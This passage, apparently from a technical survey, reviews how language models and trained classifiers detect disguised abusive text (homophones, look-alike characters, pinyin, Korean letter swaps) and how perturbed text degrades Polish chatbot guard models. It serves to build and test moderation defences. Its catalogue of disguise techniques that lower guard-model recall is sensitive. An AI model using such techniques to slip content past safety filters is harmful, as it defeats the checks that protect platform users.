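Ma, Feng and colleagues then put each familiar disguise in a sentence and told the models which word to restore. They also tried adding three kinds of help: examples of disguises with their answers, the pinyin of the sentence and the disguised word, and an instruction to reason. In a final version, the examples included human-written reasoning.

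| What the model received | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disguised word alone | 83.3% | 62.2% | 21.6% | 5.2% |
| The word in a sentence | 89.6% | 72.3% | 29.3% | 5.8% |
| Sentence and examples | 91.0% | 73.2% | 35.6% | 15.6% |
| Sentence and pinyin | 89.6% | 72.3% | 26.9% | 3.6% |
| Sentence and instruction to reason | 87.1% | 71.8% | 27.7% | 9.9% |
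| Sentence and examples with reasoning | 91.0% | 76.2% | 40.0% | 16.4% |

Context helped all four models, but it also introduced some errors. When given each word in a sentence, DeepSeek-R1 restored 40 that it had missed when given the word alone, but it missed 17 that it had previously restored.

Instructing the models to reason helped only Llama. In one failure, a model correctly restored 非珠牛 (fēi zhū niú, roughly "not pearl cow") to "non-mainstream" (非主流, fēizhǔliú) when given the word alone. When told to reason about the word in a sentence about music, it interpreted the first two characters as "African" (非洲, fēizhōu), treated "cow" as a mistake for "drum", and answered "African drum". "Cow" (niú) and "drum" (gǔ) sound nothing alike, though the reasoning seemed plausible.

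The model avoided this mistake when the examples included reasoning, because they gave it a procedure. One example uses "ginseng rooster" (人参公鸡, rénshēn gōngjī), which stands for "personal attack" (人身攻击, rénshēn gōngjī). It gives the pinyin of both phrases, shows that they match, and lists the characters the writer changed. With such examples, the model kept 非珠牛 together and found the right answer. An operator who wants the model to reason should probably show it how to compare the sounds.

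DeepSeek-V3 wrote the test sentences using the original words, and the researchers then inserted the disguises, so real posts may give fewer clues. In a small check with ten homophones and ten real sentences for each, the examples with reasoning worked about as well for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as on the artificial sentences, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 64% on the real sentences and 80% on the artificial ones.

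Second, every word the models had to restore was disguised, so the test could not measure false alarms. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* warns that a few disguised toxic examples in a prompt can lead a model to label normal Chinese text as toxic. An operator who adds examples should include harmless ones, such as "Miss Li" written for "understand", and test the filter on ordinary posts.

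### Why studies disagree about pinyin

Studies disagree on whether adding pinyin helps a language model read homophones. It should help, because words that look unrelated in characters may have the same pinyin. *Lost in Pronunciation* found that it recovered much of the lost accuracy, but Xiao and colleagues, as well as Ma, Feng and colleagues, concluded that it was of little use.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

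| Study | Task | Disguises | Models | Effect of adding pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Judge whether a sentence is offensive | Made by software | GPT-4o and three small models with extra training | Higher scores in four comparisons, lower in four |
| *Lost in Pronunciation* | Judge whether a comment is offensive | Written by users | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B | F1 higher by 0.054 and 0.041 |
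| Ma, Feng and colleagues | Restore one marked word | Collected from users, in artificial sentences | Two small models and two reasoning models | No overall change for the reasoning models, lower accuracy for the small ones |

The papers disagree less than their conclusions imply. Xiao and colleagues write that pinyin lowered every model's performance, but their scores are mixed. On the disguised sentences, pinyin raised GPT-4o's score from 0.677 to 0.689 with English instructions and lowered it from 0.638 to 0.630 with Chinese ones. It also raised both scores of one small model, Mistral-7B. In an earlier version of the study, which used a different method to choose the words to disguise, pinyin helped GPT-4o in both languages but none of the small models.

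The gains on real comments were also modest. With pinyin, GPT-4o found 16 more of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged three more harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B found 14 more and wrongly flagged two more. Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions, since the plain request warned that the text might contain homophones, while the one with pinyin told the model to judge the pinyin and the text together.

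The kind of model probably matters most. Yue and colleagues split the idiom task into two separate requests, first asking models to convert the characters to pinyin and then to find the idiom from the pinyin. The table compares this with asking for the idiom directly.

| Model | Idiom from characters | Characters to pinyin | Idiom from pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 15.2% | 95.6% | 82.6% |
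| GPT-4o | 61.8% | 99.6% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o gave the correct pinyin for 99.6% of the strings and identified 94.6% of the idioms from their pinyin. If its errors in the two steps were independent, it would get about 94% right by doing both in sequence. When asked to identify the idioms directly from the strings, it got only 61.8% right, apparently because it often did not use the pronunciation. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers and so could work out the pinyin itself, gained almost nothing from splitting the task.

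This fits most of the other results. *Lost in Pronunciation* added pinyin for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, two fairly capable models without a separate reasoning stage, and both improved. Ma, Feng and colleagues tested four models, two of which (o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) already reason before answering. Pinyin corrected 15 of DeepSeek-R1's answers but made 15 others wrong.

Small model size does not explain why pinyin failed to help Qwen2.5-7B, since the similarly small Qwen3-8B did very well with pinyin on idioms. One reason may be that four syllables nearly always identify a single idiom, whereas the two syllables of an ordinary word can match many words. The idiom test also used exact homophones and showed the models only pinyin, while HomoP-CN left the misleading characters in the prompt and used many near-homophones. *Lost in Pronunciation* left out tone marks, which makes words that differ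 only in tone look the same but also increases the number of possible matches.

Xiao and colleagues found that replacing the characters with pinyin altogether lowered GPT-4o's score on undisguised sentences from 0.796 to 0.741, because pinyin merges words that characters distinguish. On disguised sentences, it raised the score slightly, from 0.638 to 0.665. An operator could keep the advantages of both by asking the model for a restored version based on the pinyin, then showing it the original and restored text together when asking for a verdict. The second request would add some expense, so it might make sense only for posts that a cheaper check flags as suspicious.

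Explicitly converting text to its pronunciation may help less in English, where spelling already represents sound, if imperfectly. A model can partly infer the pronunciation of "seggs" from its letters. Yue and colleagues expect conversion to matter less in languages with regular spelling, such as Italian.

### What newer models can do

These three benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the results an operator can get now. Tests of 2026 models use other material, so they measure general improvement but not performance on the RedNote comments.

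The closest comparison is Liu and colleagues' test, which used disguised gambling and fraud messages. In the table, "everything correct" means that a model got the wording, purpose and web address right.

| Model | Everything correct | Address correct | Errors per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.3% | 94.3% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 95.2% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 92.9% | 1.6 |
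| Kimi K3 | 65.6% | 84.6% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.7% | 73.4% | 16.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16.1% | 35.2% | 20.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, made about a fourteenth as many character errors as GPT-5.2, which the same company released in 2025. Kimi K3 made about as many errors as GPT-5.4 but got the address wrong three times as often. One wrong character in an address can send an investigator to a different website, so an operator who needs names, numbers or addresses should test those separately.

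The scores do not separate homophones from other disguises, such as look-alike and split characters. They also cannot measure how often a model would "restore" an ordinary message into something its writer did not mean, because all the messages were disguised, as in HomoP-CN.

Language models still differ greatly in how well they judge disguised posts. In Wang and colleagues' tests of split characters, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged 91% to 96% of the disguised posts whose originals it had judged correctly, depending on which words the researchers disguised. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, was 54% to 79%. A platform that checks millions of posts a day may be able to afford only the smaller kind.

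## Training a detector to handle disguised words

A platform that can afford only a small model can train it to cope with disguises. Researchers have tried three designs.

| Design | What happens to a message | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore, then classify | One model writes out the target words, and another judges the restored text | A moderator can read the restored text, and an ordinary classifier can judge it |
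| Add the sound | The classifier receives the pronunciation as well as the spelling | Training needs no disguised examples |
| Train on disguises | The classifier learns from disguised texts and judges the raw message | No separate step slows the filter down or adds mistakes |

### Restoring the text first

C2TU restores Chinese text without training, but it can restore only the words on its list. A trained restorer can attempt any word, though it needs many pairs of disguised and plain texts to learn from. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built KOTOX, a Korean collection of such pairs, in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*.

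A Korean character is a block of letters that spells one syllable. For example, 김 (kim) combines ㄱ (k), ㅣ (i) and ㅁ (m). A writer can change one letter in a block and still leave the word readable. Experts in Korean linguistics studied disguised reviews on sites such as Agoda and Google Maps, and researchers turned the patterns into 17 rules in five categories. The table gives English equivalents and shows how often HateBERT, a small classifier trained on KOTOX, misjudged texts in each category. The categories overlap because every text combines several rules.

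| What the rule changes | English equivalent | Texts misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | "krazy kat" for "crazy cat" | 27% |
| Shape | "h@te sp33ch" for "hate speech" | 29% |
| Language or script | "see you mañana" for "see you tomorrow" | 29% |
| Order or spacing | "fnuny sentnece" for "funny sentence" | 35% |
| Added symbols | "what ♡ a «fool»" for "what a fool" | 36% |

The researchers started with 7,555 pairs of Korean sentences, each with a neutral sentence and a toxic version of it. They removed mislabelled, garbled and repetitive pairs, which left 2,294. Software then disguised both sentences in each pair three times, using two rules, then three, then four. This produced 6,882 sets, each containing a neutral sentence, a toxic one and a disguised version of each. Because the neutral sentences are disguised too, a classifier can't succeed by labelling every disguised sentence toxic.

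Lee and colleagues tested restoration by giving models the disguised neutral sentences and comparing the output with the originals. They used two measures, both scored from 0 to 100. BERTScore compares two texts' meanings through their contextual vectors, and chrF counts the short runs of characters the texts share.

| Restorer | BERTScore | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions only | 66.0 | 15.3 |
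| Qwen2.5-7B, with five examples | 68.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on KOTOX | 77.9 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4.1, with five examples | 87.2 | 52.6 |
| Native speakers, on 500 of the texts | 95.6 | 82.1 |

Training more than doubled the small model's chrF, but the model still scored far below native speakers. It also did worse on 144 real disguised reviews, scoring 22.0 chrF.

The trained model's mistakes are hard for a classifier or moderator to spot from the restored text alone. Disguised characters survived in only 1% of its outputs, and the rest were nearly always fluent Korean. When the model could not recover the original, it made up content. For example, it turned a disguised "seafood" into "beef", "spicy taste" into "delicious" and "Netflix" into "inside".

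Lee and colleagues tested classification separately, on texts that no model had restored. The table shows the F1 scores of two classifiers after different kinds of training.

| Training texts | XLM-R, plain | XLM-R, disguised | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.951 | 0.537 | 0.919 | 0.700 |
| Disguised | 0.963 | 0.896 | 0.920 | 0.850 |
| Both | 0.962 | 0.881 | 0.927 | 0.869 |

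The 0.537 is unreliable because the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.27 across three runs. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 0.48 for the 0.951 beside it, which is impossible for an average so close to 1. The RoBERTa figures vary less across runs and show the same pattern. Classifiers trained on disguised texts did much better on disguised texts and no worse on plain ones.

KOTOX therefore supports direct classification at least as much as restoration. A classifier makes only one decision about each text, so it can often succeed when restoring every word would be too hard. Added symbols are an exception, because the classifier did worst on them while the restorer removed them almost perfectly. An operator could strip these symbols with a simple program before classifying the text.

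### Adding the sound

In *PHISH in MESH*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) object that collecting disguised examples is expensive, and that a detector trained on one kind of disguise may fit that kind too closely. Their defence for Korean, MESH, is trained only on ordinary labelled comments. An existing program converts each comment into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and the classifier receives both the phonemes and the text.

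MESH combines the two through attention. A model such as BERT processes text in a stack of blocks, and an attention layer in each block updates the vector of every piece of text with information from other pieces:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The queries, Q, come from the pieces the layer is updating. The keys, K, and values, V, come from the pieces that supply the information, and d is the number of entries in each key vector. Multiplying queries by keys gives a relevance score for every pair of pieces. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses the weights to average the values.

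In ordinary self-attention, Q, K and V all come from the text. MESH uses cross-attention, in which Q comes from the text while K and V come from the phonemes. It has two versions:

- seq-MESH keeps the self-attention layer in each block and adds a cross-attention layer after it.
- dir-MESH replaces self-attention with cross-attention, so that misread text has less chance to distort later layers.

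Sound should help a detector because disguises can break up the text it receives. In the most heavily disguised comments from one collection, BERT could not recognise 34.2% of the text pieces, compared with 20.7% of the phoneme pieces.

Kim and colleagues used two collections of online comments, K-HATERS (104,112 comments) and KoLD (40,429). For the tests, software replaced one or two letters per syllable with similar-sounding ones in 10%, 20% or 30% of the syllables it could change. The table shows F1 on KoLD, averaged over ten runs, for the original comments and the most heavily disguised ones.

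| Base model | Ordinary version, plain → disguised | dir-MESH, plain → disguised | seq-MESH, plain → disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.751 → 0.566 | 0.759 → 0.689 | 0.795 → 0.709 |
| RoBERTa | 0.726 → 0.416 | 0.759 → 0.696 | 0.759 → 0.693 |
| KCBERT | 0.775 → 0.692 | 0.777 → 0.724 | 0.814 → 0.727 |

KCBERT improved the least, probably because its developers trained it on online comments, which already contain odd spellings. The gains were also smaller when the words were less heavily disguised. On K-HATERS, dir-MESH sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary model.

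Some of seq-MESH's advantage has little to do with disguise. On K-HATERS, it raised BERT's F1 on the original comments from 0.738 to 0.789. Under the heaviest disguise, it lost 9.3 points while ordinary BERT lost 7.5, so it still scored higher only because it had started higher. Kim and colleagues take the improvement on original comments as a sign that real comments already contain sound-based disguises. But seq-MESH also has an extra layer in every block, which could improve a classifier on its own. Testing a version with the same extra layer but no phonemes would show how much the phonemes contribute.

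MESH depends on the program that produces the phonemes, so a wrong pronunciation can cause errors. Its design also doesn't particularly help with look-alike characters or code words.

### Training on disguised examples

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, made disguised training data from an existing collection of Chinese posts, COLD. Their dataset, HED-COLD, has 10,000 sentences, about half of them offensive. They built it in four steps:

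1. For each word, they collected up to three alternatives that Google's Chinese typing software suggested. The software accepts pinyin and also wubi, a method based on the shapes of characters, so some alternatives may look like the original instead of sounding like it.
2. They put these alternatives into the sentences. For example, "northeast" (东北, dōngběi) became 东百 (dōng bǎi).
3. They changed the order of some phrases without changing the meaning.
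4. They used a language model to compare each new sentence with its original, and discarded pairs whose similarity was below 0.6. In a sample that people checked, about 96% of the remaining pairs had kept their meaning and tone.

The training uses 7,000 of these sentences and 25,726 ordinary ones. The model first judges and interprets an original sentence. It then receives the disguised version and learns to give the same judgment and interpretation. A final stage reduces the output to 0 for harmless or 1 for offensive. Wu and colleagues describe the training as teaching the model links between spelling, sound and meaning, but the examples contain only characters, so the model has to infer the role of sound from the pairs.

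The table shows the F1 of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with and without this training. The last two rows use ToxiCloakCN, whose disguises came from different software.

| Test | Trained on COLD only | With homophone training |
|---|---|---|
| COLD, plain | 0.679 | 0.848 |
| HED-COLD, disguised | 0.653 | 0.876 |
| ToxiCloakCN, plain | 0.693 | 0.701 |
| ToxiCloakCN, homophones | 0.624 | 0.725 |

The model improved almost as much on plain COLD sentences as on HED-COLD, so better training in general may explain much of the gain. Two older models, BERT and a Chinese version of RoBERTa, gained only 0.033 and 0.020 on HED-COLD. The test disguises also came from the same dictionary as the training disguises, which made them easier.

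ToxiCloakCN gives better evidence because the model's score hardly changed on its plain sentences but rose by 0.101 on its disguised ones. Five other models also improved on ToxiCloakCN's homophones, by 0.069 to 0.171. All six then scored slightly higher on the disguised sentences than on the plain versions. Disguise should not make a sentence easier to judge, so the models may have learned to treat some traces of substitution as signs of abuse.

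Bad training examples can hurt a detector more than having none. The F1 of Wu and colleagues' model on HED-COLD fell from 0.876 to 0.803 when they left out the homophones, and to 0.747 when they kept the homophones but skipped the similarity check. An operator who generates disguises automatically should therefore check that each one still means the same as the original.

### Learning to restore but answering in one pass

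ReCAST, Huang and colleagues' system for Chinese text messages, uses restoration only during training. It has a large "teacher" model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a much smaller "student", Qwen3.5-9B, which does the filtering.

The 30,000 training examples are a mixture of messages that people labelled and messages that the teacher wrote and disguised. Another check by the teacher flagged doubtful examples, which people then corrected. The student learns in two stages:

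1. It practises the full answer, which covers the disguises and the restored message as well as the category. If a message contains 薇信 in place of 微信 (Wēixìn, the app WeChat), for instance, the student should mark it as a homophone and restore it.
2. It practises giving only the category. One example in ten still asks for the full answer, so that the student keeps its ability to restore. Without these reminders, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.5%.

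In use, the student takes the raw message and outputs only the category. Huang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 real messages, about a quarter of them harmless and the rest split fairly evenly between fraud, gambling and pornography. The first five systems in the table use the same student model. Recall counts a risky message as caught if the system put it in any risky category, even the wrong one. The last column gives the average wait when the server was handling 256 requests at once.

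| System | Accuracy | Recall | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, no training | 62.8% | 69.5% | 0.65 s |
| Trained on categories alone | 75.8% | 79.2% | 0.67 s |
| The same, with 20,000 more disguised examples | 80.6% | 85.1% | 0.68 s |
| Restore, then classify | 83.4% | 86.2% | 1.42 s |
| ReCAST | 86.6% | 89.5% | 0.71 s |
| The teacher itself | 92.2% | 94.1% | Not reported |

Restoring disguised words before classifying a message worked better than adding disguised examples to the training data, and ReCAST worked better still in half the time. But the comparison may be slightly unfair to the restore-first method, because its classifier was trained on raw messages and then tested on restored ones. Training it on restored messages might have narrowed ReCAST's 3.2-point lead.

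The researchers also tested RoCBert, a Chinese model that combines meaning, sound and appearance. It has about 0.1 billion parameters, compared with the student's 9 billion, but it reached 79.1% accuracy, while the student reached 75.8% after training on categories alone. Information about sound and shape may therefore partly make up for a model's small size.

ReCAST wrongly flagged 7 of the 250 harmless messages (2.8%), mostly notices from banks and other financial services. The system that restored the words first had the same rate, and the student trained only on categories had a rate of 6.8%. But none of the harmless messages contained a deliberate disguise, so a model could do well on this test by treating any disguise as a sign of risk. That would be a serious fault on a social network, where the model could flag a sex educator for writing "seggs".

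### When disguises barely change the score

Some detectors seem to cope with homophones without special preparation. In *Calling the Bluff*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed BRACE, which identifies a conversation's topic and signs of harm, then estimates the harm's severity and type. They altered the text of 500 of their test conversations in several ways. Before the changes, BRACE separated harmful from harmless conversations with an F1 of 0.858.

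| Change | Change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Characters replaced with ones that sound or look similar | +0.011 |
| Half of the content words replaced with pinyin | −0.001 |
| 30% or 50% of the words replaced with English translations | −0.004 |
| 30% of the characters deleted | −0.082 |

Yu and colleagues caution that the small rise for similar characters may not be a real benefit, because they did not estimate the uncertainty. They add that attributing the stability to any part of BRACE would require comparing systems that differ only in whether they include that part.

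Two features of the test could also explain the small changes. Replacing words with pinyin affects only Chinese text. Chinese conversations made up 47% of the full collection, so about half of the sample may have stayed the same. A conversation contains more clues than a single sentence, so BRACE could often judge it without recovering the disguised words.

A stable score does not show that the detector interpreted the conversation correctly. In another test, Yu and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair ended with the same sentence, but one speaker supported something harmful and the other only reported or opposed it. The best version they tested classified both conversations correctly in only 2 of the 60 pairs.

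### Choosing between restoring first and classifying directly

Classifying messages directly is faster than restoring the disguised words first. In Huang and colleagues' test, one graphics chip processed 1,000 messages in 3.03 seconds with ReCAST and 6.66 seconds with separate restoration. At those rates, a service with 100 million messages a day would need about four chips for ReCAST and eight for separate restoration. Adding sound also takes extra computation to produce the phonemes and, in seq-MESH, to run the additional layers.

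A separate restorer can also pass its mistakes to the classifier. Suppose the restorer recovers the decisive word in 90% of disguised risky messages, and the classifier catches 95% of those. If the classifier misses all the others, the filter catches 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. Real losses may be smaller because other words can still reveal the subject. The operator can reduce them further by giving the classifier both the original and the restored text. Huang and colleagues instruct their model to restore only when it is confident, and never to add details missing from the message, such as phone numbers or amounts.

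Direct classification avoids restoration errors, but the detector can learn patterns specific to the software that generated its training examples. HED-COLD depends on fixed pronunciation rules and dictionaries, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge miss some informal substitutions. A trained restorer has the same weakness, since KOTOX provides only 17 rules for it to learn. ReCAST has stronger evidence in this respect because it was tested on real messages, although they came from one company and Huang and colleagues have not yet tried it on live traffic. MESH avoids the problem in training, but it was tested only on software-generated disguises.

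If a detector restores disguised words before classifying the text, a human reviewer can compare the original with the restored version to see which words changed, and reject the verdict if the detector has wrongly changed "seafood" to "beef". MESH and the HED-COLD models produce only a verdict, so an operator would need another tool to explain it.

ReCAST can classify every message in one pass, then run the slower step of writing out the disguised strings and the restored text only for the few messages that go to a reviewer. In a check of 200 disguised messages, the finished model marked exactly the right strings in 89.0%, down from 92.0% before the second stage of training.

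The reviewer would still have to treat this restoration with care, because the model produces it separately, after the verdict, and it may not show what led to the verdict. Either the restoration or the category can be correct when the other is wrong. Huang and colleagues also warn that restored text is not evidence of what the sender intended. When restoration comes first, the reviewer at least sees the text that the classifier judged.

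## Testing a detector and acting on an uncertain reading

ReCAST can restore a word incorrectly and still reach the right verdict, or the reverse. An operator should therefore score separately whether the detector found the disguise, whether it recovered the target word, and whether its final verdict was right.

Ma and colleagues scored detection and restoration separately when they tested C2TU. On ToxiCloakCN, GPT-4o's F1 for whole sentences was 0.28 for locating the disguised characters and 0.16 for restoring them, so it often found a disguise but chose the wrong word. C2TU with the larger language model scored 0.75 and 0.70. A detector that locates disguises much better than it restores them can still pick out posts for a moderator, but its restorations could mislead the moderator.

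### What a test should contain

| Material | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Disguises that people wrote | Performance on the variety of real posts |
| Disguises made by software, at several strengths | The point at which performance starts to fall |
| Target words that were not in the training data | Whether the detector has only memorised pairs of words |
| Kinds of disguise that were not in the training data | Whether it copes with a new method |
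| Harmless puns, typing errors, slang and dialect | False alarms on unusual writing |
| Quotations, news reports and objections to abuse | Whether the verdict depends on more than the word |
| A random sample of ordinary posts | The number of false alarms to expect in use |

Neither disguises made by software nor those written by researchers fully substitute for real ones. Software follows fixed rules, and Fillies and colleagues warn that the disguises they wrote by hand may not capture the variations that arise naturally.

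To test a detector on unseen target words, the operator has to remove every disguise of those words from the training data. If "seggs" is in the training set, "s3x" is a poor test of an unseen word, because both disguise "sex". A stricter method uses entirely separate sources for training and testing. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trained chatbot filters on four collections and tested them on five others with different phrasing.

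Results for unseen kinds should also stay separate, because an average can hide a complete failure. At its normal threshold, *Reflex-Guard* (2026), another chatbot filter, caught all 160 test items of two unfamiliar kinds and none of the 60 items of a third, for an average of 73%.

Harmless sentences matter as much in a test set as abusive ones. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a small Polish classifier on sentences designed to resemble hate speech. When a sentence quoted or mentioned hate to condemn it, the classifier was right only 48% to 61% of the time. A detector that restores disguised words perfectly would have the same problem, because the condemned word is in the sentence.

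An operator who tunes a detector without harmless text can also choose a useless threshold. Górski and colleagues first tuned their classifier on part of a set of 520 prompts, 505 of them about crime. The resulting threshold was so low that the classifier flagged every harmless text as crime. After they retuned it on a mixture that included harmless texts, it wrongly flagged 5.5% of the harmless texts, but its average F1 across five categories on the original prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

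### Perturbed text and chatbot guards

Small models that check a chatbot's incoming or outgoing messages are often called guards. Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), in *PL-Guard*, built a test for Polish guards with 50 texts for each of 14 kinds of harm, plus 200 harmless texts. They then made a perturbed copy, for which software drew a number from 1 to 20 for each text and made that many random changes, such as removing accents, replacing letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, swapping letters or imitating scanner errors.

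The table shows F1 for separating safe from unsafe texts, averaged over the two classes. Flagging every text would score 0.44. HerBERT is a small BERT-based model for Polish, and Llama Guard is a much larger moderation model from Meta.

| Guard | Original | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on PL-Guard's own data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| HerBERT, with two more collections | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| Llama Guard 3, with the same three collections | 0.938 | 0.814 |
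| PolyGuard-Qwen, a multilingual guard | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructed | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4.1, instructed | 0.812 | 0.559 |

The guard that did best on clean text lost 12 points, while the HerBERT version trained on the least data lost hardly any. But HerBERT had an advantage over the guards developed elsewhere, because its training and test texts came from the same annotated collection.

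PL-Guard's perturbations also imitate disguise poorly. Random errors fall on unimportant words as often as on words that reveal the meaning, and none is a deliberate homophone or pun. Most of the texts are chatbot answers, which seldom contain typing errors. The test is best suited to checking whether a guard tolerates misspellings.

In a similar test, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026, *Bielik Guard*) altered their Polish test texts in 15 ways, including changes to accents, capitals and spacing. The F1 of the larger of their two guards fell from 0.791 to 0.694. Its recall dropped from 0.835 to 0.686, but the share of harmless labels it got right barely changed (0.968 and 0.966). The alterations therefore made the guard miss more abuse but caused almost no extra false alarms.

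Górski and colleagues measured how many of their classifier's decisions changed when software altered the text. A clean-up program that replaced look-alike characters, repaired spacing and removed repeated letters prevented about two thirds of those changes. It left web addresses and numbers alone, which is a useful precaution for any program that turns digits into letters. Two Chinese benchmarks from 2026, RiskChainBench and SinoGlyphBench, are closer to deliberate disguise than these software edits, but they tested general-purpose language models rather than small guard models.

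Reusing a public test is risky because its texts may already be in the detector's training data. Górski and colleagues found 899 of PL-Guard's 900 original test texts, and 765 of the perturbed ones, in their own training data. Their classifier scored 0.997 for detecting unsafe texts and did no worse on the perturbed copy, but they discarded the result because of the overlap. They had found it by searching for identical texts, ignoring capitals and spacing. Such a search misses paraphrases and new disguises of the same sentence.

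### How rarity changes precision

Half of the comments in PCR-ToxiCN are offensive, but on a real platform disguised abuse is much rarer. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts contain it. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, GPT-4o caught 43.6% of the offensive comments and wrongly flagged 6 of the 250 harmless ones, or 2.4%. At those rates it would catch 436 of the 1,000 abusive posts and wrongly flag 2,376 of the other 99,000:

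precision = 436 / (436 + 2,376) = 15.5%

The second column of figures shows the same calculation with pinyin added to the prompt, which raised recall to 50% and false alarms to 9 in 250.

| | Plain question | With pinyin |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on PCR-ToxiCN | 0.597 | 0.651 |
| Abusive posts caught, of 1,000 | 436 | 500 |
| Harmless posts flagged, of 99,000 | 2,376 | 3,564 |
| Precision on the 100,000 posts | 15.5% | 12.3% |
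| F1 on the 100,000 posts | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Using pinyin raises F1 on the balanced test but lowers it on the realistic mixture. It catches 64 more cases but adds an average of nearly 19 false alarms for each one.

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because every harmless comment in PCR-ToxiCN contains a sound substitution, and ordinary posts should cause fewer false alarms. If only 2% of the harmless posts contained a substitution and GPT-4o never flagged the others, it would raise about 48 false alarms without pinyin and 71 with it. Precision would then be 90% and 88%, so the extra catches would lower it only slightly.

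The false alarm rates are also uncertain, since they are based on only six and nine comments out of 250. The true rate could be about 1% to 5% for the first and about 2% to 7% for the second. These ranges overlap, so pinyin may not increase false alarms at all.

Two detectors can swap rank when harmful prompts are rare. On a test set in which 44% of the prompts were harmful, Górski and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.82 for the published version of HerBERT and 0.48 for the smaller Bielik Guard. Wróbel and colleagues had compared the same two families on 3,000 prompts from real users and measured a precision of 31.6% for HerBERT and 77.7% for Bielik Guard. Those percentages work out to about 65 correct flags and 141 false ones for HerBERT, and 66 correct and 19 false for Bielik Guard. The counts are not strictly comparable, because HerBERT covers more kinds of harm and the researchers judged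 each guard by its own categories.

An operator can get such figures by running the detector silently on live posts and having people check a sample. Checking only flagged posts gives precision but not recall, which Wróbel and colleagues did not measure on the real prompts. Estimating recall takes a lot of checking. In the example above, GPT-4o would miss 564 abusive posts among the 97,188 it did not flag, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would contain only about six. Sampling more heavily from posts with unusual strings or middling scores would find more, but the recall estimate would then need correcting for the uneven sampling.

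### Missing context and double meanings

Some posts stay uncertain even for a good detector, either because the wording fits two meanings and the writer intended only one, or because the writer intended both. "The corn was great last night" is an example of the first kind, since it could refer to dinner or to porn. A farmer's joke that "They flagged my channel for too much corn" is an example of the second, since it relies on both meanings.

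More context can settle what the post about last night means. The thread may be about a barbecue, or the account may have posted recipes for years. A chatbot's reply usually shows how the chatbot interpreted the message. Account history needs care, though, because some recorded violations may be mistakes. A sex educator whose posts were wrongly removed several times would look like a repeat offender.

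More context about the farmer would only confirm that the joke has two meanings. Someone still has to interpret the rule to decide whether it covers a joke like this.

A detector that splits 100% between the two meanings gives the same result for both posts. Scoring each meaning separately distinguishes the posts, as these invented numbers show.

| Post | Food meaning intended | Porn meaning intended |
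|---|---|---|
| "Boil the corn for five minutes" | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| "The corn was great last night" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "They flagged my channel for too much corn" | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Existing tests say little about either problem. PCR-ToxiCN, for instance, leaves out unclear comments and gives each of the others a single label.

Disagreement between annotators can help find uncertain posts. The texts in Bielik Guard's training data had seven or eight ratings each on average, and the training target for each category was the share of raters who chose it, not a yes-or-no label. A split vote may mean that the text lacks information, that it has two meanings, or that people disagree about what is offensive. Showing the raters the whole thread would help separate these causes. If they then agree, they lacked context in the first vote.

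A language model can also report its uncertainty in a structured form. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, a 2026 study of whole conversations, the model gives separate labels for intent and content, a confidence from 1 to 5 and a short reason. A conversation counts as a violation if either label is positive. A moderation system should instead keep the two labels separate, since a nurse who quotes a drug seller's code word repeats the content without sharing the intent.

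### Choosing an action

When a detector is unsure about a post, an operator can allow it, ask the writer about it, limit its reach, send it to a human reviewer or remove it. The choice depends on the probability p that the post breaks the rule and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Suppose that leaving an abusive post up costs 10 units, removing a harmless one costs 30, and a moderator's review costs 2. If the moderator always decides correctly, the expected costs are

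allow: 10p

remove: 30(1 − p)

review: 2

The expected loss is lowest if the operator allows the post when p is below 0.20, removes it when p is above about 0.93, and sends it to a person for review in between. At the 15.5% precision calculated earlier, an average flagged post would not be worth reviewing. At 90% precision it would be, but the operator still should not remove it automatically.

Limiting a post, such as by no longer recommending it, does less damage than removal if the detector is wrong, but also less good if it is right. Suppose limiting carries a loss of 4 units for an abusive post and 6 for a harmless one. Review then always has a lower loss than limiting, but if no moderator is free, limiting is the best choice when p is between 0.50 and about 0.86. The platform should tell the writer that it has limited the post, because unexplained limits feed the rumours that lead people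 to disguise words.

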